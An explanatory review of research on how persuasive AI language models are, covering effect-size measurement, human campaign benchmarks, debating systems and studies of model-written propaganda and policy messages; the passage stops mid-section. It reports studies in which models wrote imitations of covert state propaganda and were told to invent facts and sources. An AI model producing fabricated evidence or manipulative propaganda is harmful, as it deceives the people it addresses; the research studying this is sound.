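# How well AI systems persuade people: experiments and evidence

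## How persuasion is measured and how much humans achieve

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers most often study large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that learn to write from enormous amounts of text. A political campaign can use an LLM to write leaflets, or to talk with voters one at a time and answer their objections. Charities, advertisers, health services and fraudsters can do the same. Programs meant to influence people date back to the 1960s, but researchers only began measuring how language models affect opinions around 2021.

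A six-point change of opinion in a persuasion experiment may be a lot or very little, depending on the scale, who took part, what the comparison group did meanwhile and how soon afterwards the researchers asked. It also depends on how much a human persuader would have achieved, and decades of research suggest that this is usually modest.

### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions

A belief is something a person holds to be true, for instance that charging cars to enter a city centre would cut traffic. An attitude is how much the person favours or opposes something, such as the charge. Surveys usually measure it on a scale from 0 to 100. An intention is a plan to act, and behaviour is the act itself, such as voting, signing or paying. A change in one does not always change the others. Someone can accept a new fact about traffic and still dislike the charge as much as before, or come to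 favour a cause without doing anything for it.

Most experiments measure attitudes, because a rating takes seconds to collect and registers small shifts. A few recent ones measure actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had a model try to get participants to sign real UK petitions, and analysed signing separately from attitude change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured donations of real money, and AI did more than three times as well as professional canvassers at getting them.

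Asking people whether an argument was convincing is a weaker measure of persuasion than comparing their views before and after reading it, because readers can admire a text without changing their minds. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, make this distinction explicitly and count only the change between ratings given before and after reading.

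Persuasion in this broad sense includes manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation uses cognitive biases or misrepresentation in ways that degrade a person's decision-making.

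### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran one of the largest experiments of the usual type, with 76,977 adults in the UK recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace that pays people to take part in research. Participants first rated how far they agreed with a political statement. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them, for between two and ten turns, or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

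Randomization makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. The control group matters because people's ratings often change with their mood, the news or simply having thought about the question, and a before-and-after comparison alone would count all of those changes as persuasion. Many researchers also use an active control, meaning a similar experience without the persuasion. In the petition experiment, the control participants chatted with a model about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. If a pleasant 15-minute chat with a model makes people more agreeable in general, it affects both groups equally and cancels out when they are compared.

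The treatment can be a static message, which the persuadee (the person someone is trying to persuade) reads without replying, or a conversation in which the persuader responds to what the persuadee writes. Careful studies end with a follow-up to measure durability, the share of the immediate effect that remains. One month after one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

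### From two averages to an effect size

Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge cars for entering the centre". Half of them then talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, and the other half talk with it about recycling. Afterwards the first group averages 54 out of 100 and the second 48:

Persuasive effect = mean(treatment) − mean(control) = 54 − 48 = 6 percentage points (pp) of the scale

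If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 30 points, and each group has 500 people, the standard error of the difference is √(30²/500 + 30²/500), or about 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 2.3 to 9.7. This calculation doesn't use the first rating. If the first rating correlates at 0.8 with the final one, adjusting for it reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points and narrows the interval to between 3.8 and 8.2.

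Points on a 0–100 scale do not compare directly with points on a seven-step scale. Cohen's d removes the units by dividing by the spread:

d = (mean(treatment) − mean(control)) / standard deviation = 6 / 30 = 0.20

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dalmiere and colleagues found a d of 0.30 between texts from a model with extra training on persuasive arguments and texts from the same model without that training. They found a d of −0.01 between texts by GPT-4, now an old model, and a neutral text. Studies with a yes-or-no outcome often report an odds ratio (OR) instead, and the usual conversion is d = ln(OR) × √3/π. For example, a well-known debate experiment found an 81.2% rise in the odds of agreement (an OR of 1.812), which converts to a d of 0.33.

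Economists often prefer the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow set out in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (2010). It is the share of people not yet convinced whom exposure converts. It needs a yes-or-no outcome, so count as a supporter anyone who gives the congestion charge more than 50. Say that 53% of the treatment group and 46% of the control group qualify:

Persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

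Here y_T and y_C are the shares of supporters in the treatment and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that received the message, and y_0 is the share who would support the charge without any message. The control group's 46% can serve as an estimate of y_0. If everyone in the treatment group had the conversation and nobody in the control group did, the rate is 0.07 / 1 × 1 / 0.54, or 13%. If a fifth of the treatment group closed the window before the chat began, the same seven-point difference came from fewer people, so the rate rises to 16%.

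So the same experiment gives figures of 6, 0.20 and 13%, and a headline could use any of them. The persuasion rate is the most misleading of the three when support is already high. A rise from 90% to 97% is also seven points, but it gives a persuasion rate of 70% because only 10% of people were left to persuade.

### Where the measurement can go wrong

A demand effect is a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researchers want. The design above is prone to it. Someone who rates a congestion charge, hears a chatbot argue for it and then gets the same question again will almost certainly guess the study's purpose, and a cooperative participant may raise their rating by a few points out of politeness. An active control only partly solves this, because participants who chatted about recycling instead have no reason to change their answers about the congestion charge to please the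 researchers.

Research on door-to-door campaigning has a better remedy. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a canvassing organisation first enrolled voters by mail in an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural matters. Canvassers later visited these voters and delivered either a persuasive script or a placebo script. Everyone who had opened the door in either group then received follow-up surveys, which few would connect with the visit. The paper also examines experiments that compare official vote counts between precincts, and so don't rely on survey answers that respondents might adjust to please the researcher. These experiments found an average effect of −0.02 percentage points, in line with the survey-based results.

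Attrition, the loss of participants after randomization, can create the appearance of an effect where there is none. Suppose a chat changes nobody's opinion, so both groups should average 48. If 25 of the 500 treated participants, with an average rating of 10, leave because the chat annoyed them, the remaining 475 average 50, and the chat appears to have moved opinion by two points. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5% of participants after assignment and saw signs that the losses differed somewhat between conditions. They therefore filled in each missing final rating with that person's first rating, which assumes the dropouts' opinions had not changed, and their main results held. Follow-ups weeks later usually lose far more people, which makes estimates of durability less reliable than estimates of the immediate effect.

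The choice of topics can push results in either direction. If most people already rate a policy at 95, even a good persuader cannot move them far and will look weak. To avoid this ceiling effect, Hackenburg and colleagues began with ten issues on which public support was moderate. Choosing topics on which people change their minds easily makes persuaders look stronger. Dalmiere and colleagues took their ten questions, including whether the penny should stay in circulation, from those on which people had changed their minds most in earlier work. Effects on such questions are a poor guide to effects on abortion or immigration. The number of topics and messages also matters. An experiment with one leaflet on one subject tests only that leaflet, however many people read it. Hackenburg and colleagues later covered 707 issues so that no single issue could determine the result.

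Participants recruited on Prolific are paid for their attention, and in this study they also had to pass a writing test before they could start. Their persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although two turns were enough to earn the fee. Most people would not spend nine minutes with a political chatbot outside a study. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) name the main doubts about external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the experiment: in ordinary life people choose whether to talk with a persuasive AI, rival messages compete for their attention, and they can ignore any source they like. Field experiments address these doubts directly because they randomize people in the course of their ordinary activity. Most evidence on human campaigners comes from field experiments, but very little of the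 evidence on AI does.

#### Simulated persuadees

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to stand in for the person being persuaded or to judge which of two arguments would be more convincing. This would make it much easier for developers to test every new model for persuasiveness, but it works only if the language models' responses to arguments match people's.

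Chen, Chen and Li (2026) checked this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to attack it and award a mark to any reply that changed their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where only one reply in each pair had earned the mark. Eight models then played the post's author and judged each reply separately on whether it had changed their view.

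The models' judgments agreed poorly with those of the human authors. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They were wrong in 41 to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The best score came from GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so the weakness is not limited to older systems. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had persuaded people, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted many that had not. Purely emotional appeals persuaded the human authors 42% of the time and the models 24%. People favored replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Taking a vote among several models would not help much, because they agree with one another far more than with people.

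The comparison has weaknesses. People who invite strangers to change their minds are unusual, some of the "failed" replies may have succeeded later in the same exchange, and the models had no information about the author except the post. A simulated persuadee with a detailed profile might do better. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) takes a more structured approach. Its simulator splits each persuasive message into separate claims, uses them to update a network of probabilities that represents the persuadee's beliefs, and only then puts the updated beliefs into words. The paper also reports real conversations with 171 people. Until a simulator has matched that sort of human data across many topics, a persuasion score from simulated people is best read as evidence about language models.

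### What human persuaders achieve

The modern experimental study of persuasion began with Carl Hovland, a psychologist who studied army training films during the Second World War and then built a research programme at Yale. His group divided persuasion into parts that an experimenter can vary one at a time: the source, the message, the channel and the audience. In a classic 1951 experiment, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people identical articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the advantage had disappeared four weeks later. Serious persuasion research has included follow-ups ever since.

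By the 1980s, persuasion research had produced conflicting results, with source credibility or argument quality mattering in some experiments and not in others. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed an explanation in their elaboration likelihood model (1986). People who are motivated and able to think about a message take the "central route", in which they weigh the arguments, and the resulting attitude changes tend to last. People who are distracted or indifferent take the "peripheral route", in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise, and the resulting changes are less stable. This is a further reason for caution about paid online samples. Participants who have to read and answer every message are in close to ideal conditions for the central route, so an argument full of facts may persuade them more than it would someone half-watching television.

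To estimate how much professional persuaders sway ordinary voters, Kalla and Broockman gathered 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising in American elections and added nine of their own. The averages below are in percentage points of the vote among people the campaign reached. A primary is an election within one party, and a ballot measure is a public vote on a proposal.

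| Situation | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, personal contact in the last two months, with the authors' own studies added | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
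| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

The first row means that close to a general election, a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Poor canvassing does not explain this, because the organisation behind the nine new studies raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary in Philadelphia, but its pooled effect near the 2016 general election was −0.005 standard deviations.

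Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by what voters already have. In a general election, the ballot shows each candidate's party, which is enough for most people to decide, and by the final weeks the news has already given voters the arguments they care about. Primaries and ballot measures offer no party label, so new information can influence voters more. The ballot-measure figure supports this well. Kalla and Broockman call the primary figure clearly significant, but it is weaker than that because its interval includes zero and a few small studies with very large estimates raise the average.

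Persuasive effects can fade within weeks. Television advertising for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas moved support by more than five points when researchers asked immediately, but the effect was gone within a week. In Ohio in 2016, doorstep conversations in late August and early September raised support for a Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, but no effect remained by election day. Kalla and Broockman use a rule of thumb to convert standard deviations into percentage points. In an evenly split election the vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, so one percentage point equals 0.02 standard deviations, and the Ohio effect was equal to about six points before it faded. The rule is only approximate. In the congestion-charge example, it converts a d of 0.20 into ten points, although the share of supporters rose by only seven.

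Campaigns can still matter, because they raise turnout and a shift of half a point can decide a close race. Candidates can also win or lose votes by changing their positions, which these experiments do not test.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides a cleaner series of tests of advertising alone. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the researchers showed real campaign advertisements or a placebo to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments, repeating the design week after week. More than nine in ten of those who saw an advertisement remembered seeing one. According to the recalculated figures in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the average advertisement raised a candidate's favourability by 0.056 of a point on the rating scale. It raised vote choice by 0.7 pp with a standard error of the same size,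 which is indistinguishable from zero. Attack advertisements did no better than positive ones, and voters in battleground states reacted much like voters elsewhere.

These advertising experiments are a fairer benchmark for chatbots than studies of campaign contact near election day, because both the advertising and the chatbot studies show something to survey respondents and ask for their opinion soon afterwards. Comparing a chatbot's effect on a 0–100 rating minutes after the chat with a canvasser's effect on votes weeks after the visit would favour the chatbot in both the outcome measured and the timing.

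Deep canvassing is the main exception to the poor record of human persuaders. The canvasser asks open questions, listens without judging, and trades personal stories with the voter instead of arguing. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people, and that the reduction was still measurable three months later. The same researchers followed up in 2020 with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. Conversations about unauthorized immigrants had no effect when canvassers used only arguments, but otherwise identical conversations that included an exchange of stories shifted attitudes by a d of 0.08 for at least four months. This is a small effect, equal to 2.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30, but it lasted far longer than most effects of campaign advertising.

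It is not clear that deep canvassing works when an AI does it. Hackenburg and colleagues included it among the eight strategies they gave their models, and it persuaded people less than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. However, they measured opinions on policy immediately after a typed chat, whereas the canvassers talked to people face to face about prejudice for ten minutes.

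## From 1966: persuasive computers and debating machines

### Computers as social actors

People were confiding in a computer program as early as the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how the program worked to show how simple it was. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword came with templates for splitting the sentence into parts and rules for turning the parts into a reply. For "It seems that you hate me", a template could pick out "you" and "me", keep the word between them and drop the rest, and a rule would then produce "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence had no keywords, ELIZA gave an all-purpose remark or a reply based on something the user had typed earlier.

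The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem competent while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. Someone who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that users supplied the understanding themselves. In a book ten years later, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, had asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is only an anecdote, and ELIZA was not designed to change anyone's mind.

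In one of their controlled experiments at Stanford University in the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues had people take a lesson on a computer and then rate how well it had taught them. People gave more favorable ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they used a second computer or a paper questionnaire, although they denied being polite to a machine. Nass's group concluded that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. Participants in later chatbot experiments may have adjusted their ratings out of the same politeness after chatting with a friendly program.

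B. J. Fogg, who had worked with Nass on some of these experiments, made persuasion by computer a field. His 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* covers interactive systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour, and describes three roles they can play. A computer can be a tool that makes an action easier, such as a form with the donor's details already filled in. It can be a medium that provides an experience, such as a simulation of driving drunk. It can also be a social actor that praises, encourages or keeps someone company. Language models have greatly expanded the last role, but a chatbot that helps someone fill in a petition is also a tool.

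In Fogg's behaviour model (2009), a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. Someone who wants to give to a charity may not do so if the form takes 20 minutes or nobody asks. The model is useful to designers, who can often shorten a form more easily than change an attitude. But it has no units for motivation or ability, so it cannot be used to predict how many more people will donate if the form is cut to two minutes.

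Computer-tailored health messages are the best-studied part of this early work. A smoker, for example, fills in a questionnaire, and a program uses the answers to choose from prewritten paragraphs. Someone who worries about gaining weight gets a paragraph on weight, and someone who has already failed to quit twice gets one on relapse. Seth Noar and colleagues (2007) combined 57 studies of tailored print materials and found an average correlation of 0.074 with health behaviour, equal to a d of about 0.15. Paul Krebs and colleagues (2010) found a similar standardized effect of 0.17 across 88 computer-tailored programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and breast screening. Programmes that questioned people repeatedly and updated their advice did better than those that questioned them once, and the effects shrank after the programmes ended.

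These effects on behaviour are small by the usual convention, but behaviour is harder to shift than a rating. Some of the trials compared tailored material with no material at all, so the averages overstate the effect of tailoring itself.

### Finding arguments in text

People had to write every paragraph in a tailoring library. Computational argumentation, a branch of computer science that grew quickly in the 2010s, tries to build software that finds arguments in existing text or composes new ones. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) gives typical definitions. A claim is a concise statement with a clear stance towards the motion, the proposal under debate. Evidence is a single sentence that clearly supports or contests the motion and gives some indication of whether a relevant belief or claim is true.

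If the motion is that a city should charge cars for entering its centre, "Congestion charges make cities healthier" is a claim, and "Hospital admissions for asthma fell by a tenth after the charge began" would be evidence. The software must also work out a sentence's stance, meaning which side it helps. "The charge did not ruin the shops, as its opponents had warned" supports the motion, but a program that only counted positive and negative words would probably put it on the wrong side.

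None of this shows whether an argument convinces anyone. To find out, researchers turned to ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used to test simulated persuadees. Posters there must explain their view in at least 500 characters, and they award a Greek letter delta to replies that change it. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected more than 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 for *Winning Arguments*. Although the posters had asked for counterarguments, about 70% of the busier discussions ended without a delta.

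In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early replies also did better among people who had never posted on the forum before. Challengers who had a few exchanges with the poster were more likely to succeed, but those who replied five times succeeded only about once in 3,000 attempts.

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning argument with a losing one that came from the same discussion and used similar vocabulary. For example, one post argued that careful drivers should be free to choose their own speed. One challenger asked who would define reckless driving and how courts would assign blame. Another described a driver at 65 miles an hour coming up behind one at 40 with barely time to react, and that reply won the delta.

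Winning replies were longer, used calmer words and included more links. The best single predictor was how little their vocabulary overlapped with the original post, which suggests that people changed their minds when they read something they had not already considered. A simple statistical model using only measures of overlap picked the winner of a pair 65.1% of the time, compared with about 60% for always picking the longer reply. Chen and colleagues found the same preference for new material on this forum ten years later.

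Tan and colleagues did not claim that any of these features caused people to change their opinions. Someone who adds links may know the subject better, and adding links without that knowledge might have no effect. Establishing the cause requires an experiment, and in 2025 researchers ran a covert experiment on the forum using comments written by AI.

### Persuasion for Good

ChangeMyView shows whose minds an argument changed, but not what those people did next. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected conversations that ended in a decision about donating money. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned one to be the persuader and the other the persuadee. The persuader received tips on strategy and had to ask for part of the persuadee's earnings for the charity Save the Children. Persuadees knew only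 that they would talk about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much they wanted to give.

The persuadee donated in 54% of the resulting 1,017 dialogues. The researchers labelled every sentence in 300 dialogues, using ten strategies. Seven are appeals: logic, emotion, the charity's credibility, a personal story, setting an example by donating, starting with a small request, and practical information about how to donate. The other three are questions, such as whether the persuadee has heard of the charity or has children. Appeals to credibility were the most common.

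Only practical information was significantly linked to donating. This fits Fogg's point about ability, but the cause could run the other way, since people who have already decided to give are likely to ask how. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so the data can't separate the two explanations. No group received a plain request without a conversation, so nobody knows how many of the 54% would have donated anyway.

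The most useful finding is that many persuadees broke their promises. Of the 236 who agreed to donate in the labelled dialogues, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised when they filled in the private form. The paper puts the first group at 43%, but 88 out of 236 is 37%. With either figure, an experiment that ended when the persuadee typed "yes" would have badly overstated how well the persuaders did.

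Wang and colleagues intended the corpus as a foundation for automated persuaders that adapt to each person. They found hints that this might work, such as emotional appeals doing better with extroverts, but warned that the sample was too small to rely on. They also trained a classifier on the labels, which identified the persuasion strategy used in a sentence with 74.8% accuracy but could not write persuasive appeals itself.

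### Project Debater

IBM had been working since 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to compose and deliver arguments in a live debate against a champion. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two minutes. Slonim and colleagues broke the task into parts and built separate software for each.

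1. **Mining arguments.** Before any debate, the system split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them by words, names and Wikipedia concepts. Once it had a motion, it retrieved promising sentences, used neural networks to rank them as claims or evidence, and classified their stance. It widened the search to related ideas, so a motion on the American two-party system could also bring up arguments about multi-party systems. It collected material for the opposing side too.
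2. **Consulting a knowledge base.** Some arguments recur across debates. Almost any proposal to ban something, for example, raises the danger of a black market. IBM's researchers wrote or edited such arguments by hand, together with replies, quotations and analogies, and the system selected those that fitted the motion.
3. **Preparing rebuttals.** The system listed claims the opponent might make. When the opponent spoke, speech recognition turned the words into text, and the software checked which of the expected claims had come up and looked for an answer to each. If the opponent made a point that was not on the list, the most it could do was give a stock response to a loaded word such as "harmful".
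4. **Building the speech.** The system removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme, chose a varied selection, smoothed the wording and fitted everything into a template. A synthetic voice read out the result.

Across 78 test motions, mined arguments supplied 41.8% of the words and the knowledge base 27%. Stock phrases made up less than 18%.

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater argued in San Francisco that governments should subsidize preschool. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship. Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported subsidies, 13% opposed them and 8% were undecided. Afterwards, 62% supported them and 30% opposed them. Natarajan won because the winner was the side that gained more support during the debate.

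The contest was lopsided because the starting vote meant Project Debater could gain at most 21 points, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. He gained 17. There was also no control group, so some of that gain may have come from people who would have changed their minds after hearing any speaker discuss the subject for ten minutes. When IBM asked which side had added more to their knowledge, 58% of the audience chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan.

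A single debate on one motion is a poor test, and Slonim and colleagues tested Project Debater more broadly, on 78 motions. Online raters read opening speeches without knowing who or what had written them. They scored Project Debater higher than every automatic alternative, including GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and somewhat lower than expert debaters. Other raters read Project Debater's opening speech, a human reply and its second speech, then rated how strongly they agreed that it had performed decently. The average rating was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. Performing decently is a low standard, however, and the raters never compared a whole debate by the machine with one by an expert.

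The failures show the limits of assembling speeches from other people's sentences. On a motion about increasing the use of artificial insemination, the system brought in arguments about livestock. Its weakest speeches were also its shortest, because little of the newspaper material passed the filters. At the Cambridge Union in November 2019, Project Debater supplied arguments to both human teams in a debate on AI. Fortune (2019) reported that it had used a point about bias to argue for AI, which is a typical stance error.

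### Language models in formal debates

Language models removed the need for most of this machinery, because one model can find a point, phrase it and answer an objection nobody prepared for. But they also invent facts and lose track of long arguments. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, addressed this by using four copies of a model, one each to search for information, plan, write and review. They collected 200 debates on 66 motions from Chinese-language competitions, involving ten experienced debaters and several AI systems. The human debaters had two days to prepare each motion. Three experienced judges voted on the outcomes, and the best versions of the system ranked about level with the humans.

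In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a larger contest between people and a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model took part in 100 written debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score.

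With 100 debates, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so the model could be slightly worse or slightly better than these debaters. The sixth-place ranking is also uncertain, since each human debated only about five times. The model scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. The model was old by the time the results came out, so they are weak evidence of what 2026 systems could do in the same format.

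*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claims. It describes DeepDebater, a system for American policy debate, in which school and college teams build cases from quoted passages known as cards. DeepDebater searches more than three million cards from real tournaments, and groups of AI agents draft and criticize each part of the case. It won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against cases written by people. Five debate coaches rated the quality of sample arguments, giving DeepDebater's an average of 4.32 out of 5 and the human ones 3.65.

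The word "superpersuasive" goes well beyond this evidence. The coaches compared three arguments by the system with three by people, and the judge in the simulated rounds was another language model, Google's Gemini. DeepDebater still won 80% when Anthropic's Claude judged the same 20 transcripts, but this offers little reassurance because Chen and colleagues found that language models' judgments of what is persuasive match one another far more than they match people's. Nobody measured whether any listeners changed their minds.

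### Winning a debate and changing a mind

Competitive debaters try to win judges' votes, not to convince each other. Judges are supposed to ignore their own opinions and decide which side argued better, so a judge can vote for a side she disagrees with without changing her mind. Winning a debate also takes different skills from persuading people. A policy debate team can lose because it left one argument unanswered, which an ordinary listener might not notice.

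Votes before and after a debate come closer to measuring persuasion, but they record the combined effect of both speakers. If each speaker moves the audience ten points in opposite directions, the vote doesn't change even though both persuaded people. In most chatbot experiments the AI argues unopposed, so an average debater could still produce a large effect. A debater can also win while most of the audience still disagrees with him, as Natarajan did in the preschool debate.

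The two outcomes do tend to go together. Belluzzo and colleagues asked raters for their opinions before and after each debate, and these tended to move towards the side the raters had named as the winner, whether human or model. Raters may have given the win to whichever side persuaded them, or they may have picked a winner for its confident style and then adjusted their opinion to match. In 2026 researchers had debate champions and AI talk with members of the public and compared how far each moved people's opinions.

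## 2021 to 2024: messages written by language models match human ones

The simplest way to test how persuasive a language model is is to give people one text to read, with no opponent and no chance to reply. Early researchers mostly asked whether readers found such texts credible. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reviews some of this work. Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that readers considered AI-written news at least as credible as human-written news. Giovanni Spitale and colleagues found that 697 people could not tell tweets by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, from tweets by real users. The participants were also slightly less likely to recognise that a tweet was false when GPT-3 had written it. Neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their mind about an issue.

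### Propaganda written by GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing its main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote 18 articles, three per topic.

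The researchers also summed up each original article in one sentence, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults rated their agreement with four of the six sentences without reading anything on those topics, then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those sentences. Agreement was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the topic, 43.5% after a GPT-3 article and 47.4% after the original propaganda. The persuasion rates were therefore about 25% for GPT-3 and 30% for the propagandists.

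Both rates are far higher than anything election campaigns achieve, and much of the difference comes from the experiment measuring beliefs rather than attitudes to the wall itself. Few respondents can have had a view on Saudi funding for the wall, so the article was probably all they had to go on, and they answered a question about its main claim minutes after reading it. Respondents gave the control ratings without reading an article, so some of the increase may also be a demand effect. But that would raise agreement after both kinds of article, so the comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists is more reliable than either figure alone.

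With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended point, and when the researchers excluded them, agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer statistically distinguishable from the originals. When the researchers gave GPT-3 their own summary sentence and corrected the language in the example articles, agreement was 46.4%. With this better prompt and only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That last figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which article would work, and the highest of three noisy averages is usually partly luck.

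The human-written articles also set a low benchmark. Only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy, and they contained typos and grammatical errors. But real propagandists had published them, so GPT-3 could have done much of the same work at lower cost. *Generative propaganda*, a later study of a state-backed website, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

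### Messages about public policy

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 participants in November and December 2022 on policies that Americans already argue about. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of banning smoking in public places, and the newer GPT-3.5 wrote 50 in favour of banning assault weapons. Ordinary people recruited online wrote another 50 on each policy from the same instructions. These writers all supported the policy they wrote about, and the researchers promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message.

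Other participants each read five of the model's messages and picked the one they thought would work best. Some readers received these selected messages. A control group read a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing. The table gives the persuasive effects on a 0–100 scale of support, with 95% intervals.

| Message | Smoking ban (1,203 people) | Assault weapons ban (2,016 people) |
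|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
| Written by the model, selected by a person | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
| Written by a person | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |

The model was 0.26 points ahead of the human writers on smoking and 0.52 points behind on guns, and neither difference was statistically significant. Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, Bai and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In both experiments, the results were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis that model and human messages worked equally well as under the alternative. In the third experiment, which had no human-written arguments, GPT-3.5 raised support for four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, by an average of 3.15 points.

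Having people select the messages added 0.94 points across the first two experiments, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so ordinary readers may have a slight ability to spot a stronger message. In the gun experiment, about 94% of those who read a GPT-3.5 message thought a human had written it, almost the same share as for the human messages. ChatGPT had only just come out, and readers today might be more suspicious.

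Every message argued for a policy that Democrats tend to favour. Across the first two experiments, stronger Democrats changed their minds more, and the model's messages worked better on people who already leaned towards the policy. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about winning over opponents or about conservative arguments. The average model message was 37 words longer than the average human one, which may have helped it slightly. Bai and colleagues measured support immediately after people read the messages, so it is unknown how long the effects lasted. They also point out that professional campaigners might have written better messages than the amateurs in the study did.

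### Five Claude models against human writers

In April 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five of its models with human writers. It used 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and took one claim from each side. For each claim, three people wrote supporting arguments of about 250 words, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus.

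Each model wrote four arguments per claim, each following a different instruction: make a compelling case to a doubter, write as an expert in rhetoric, rely on logical reasoning, or invent facts and sources where that would help. Three readers rated each claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it, and the score was the average change. The study had 3,832 participants.

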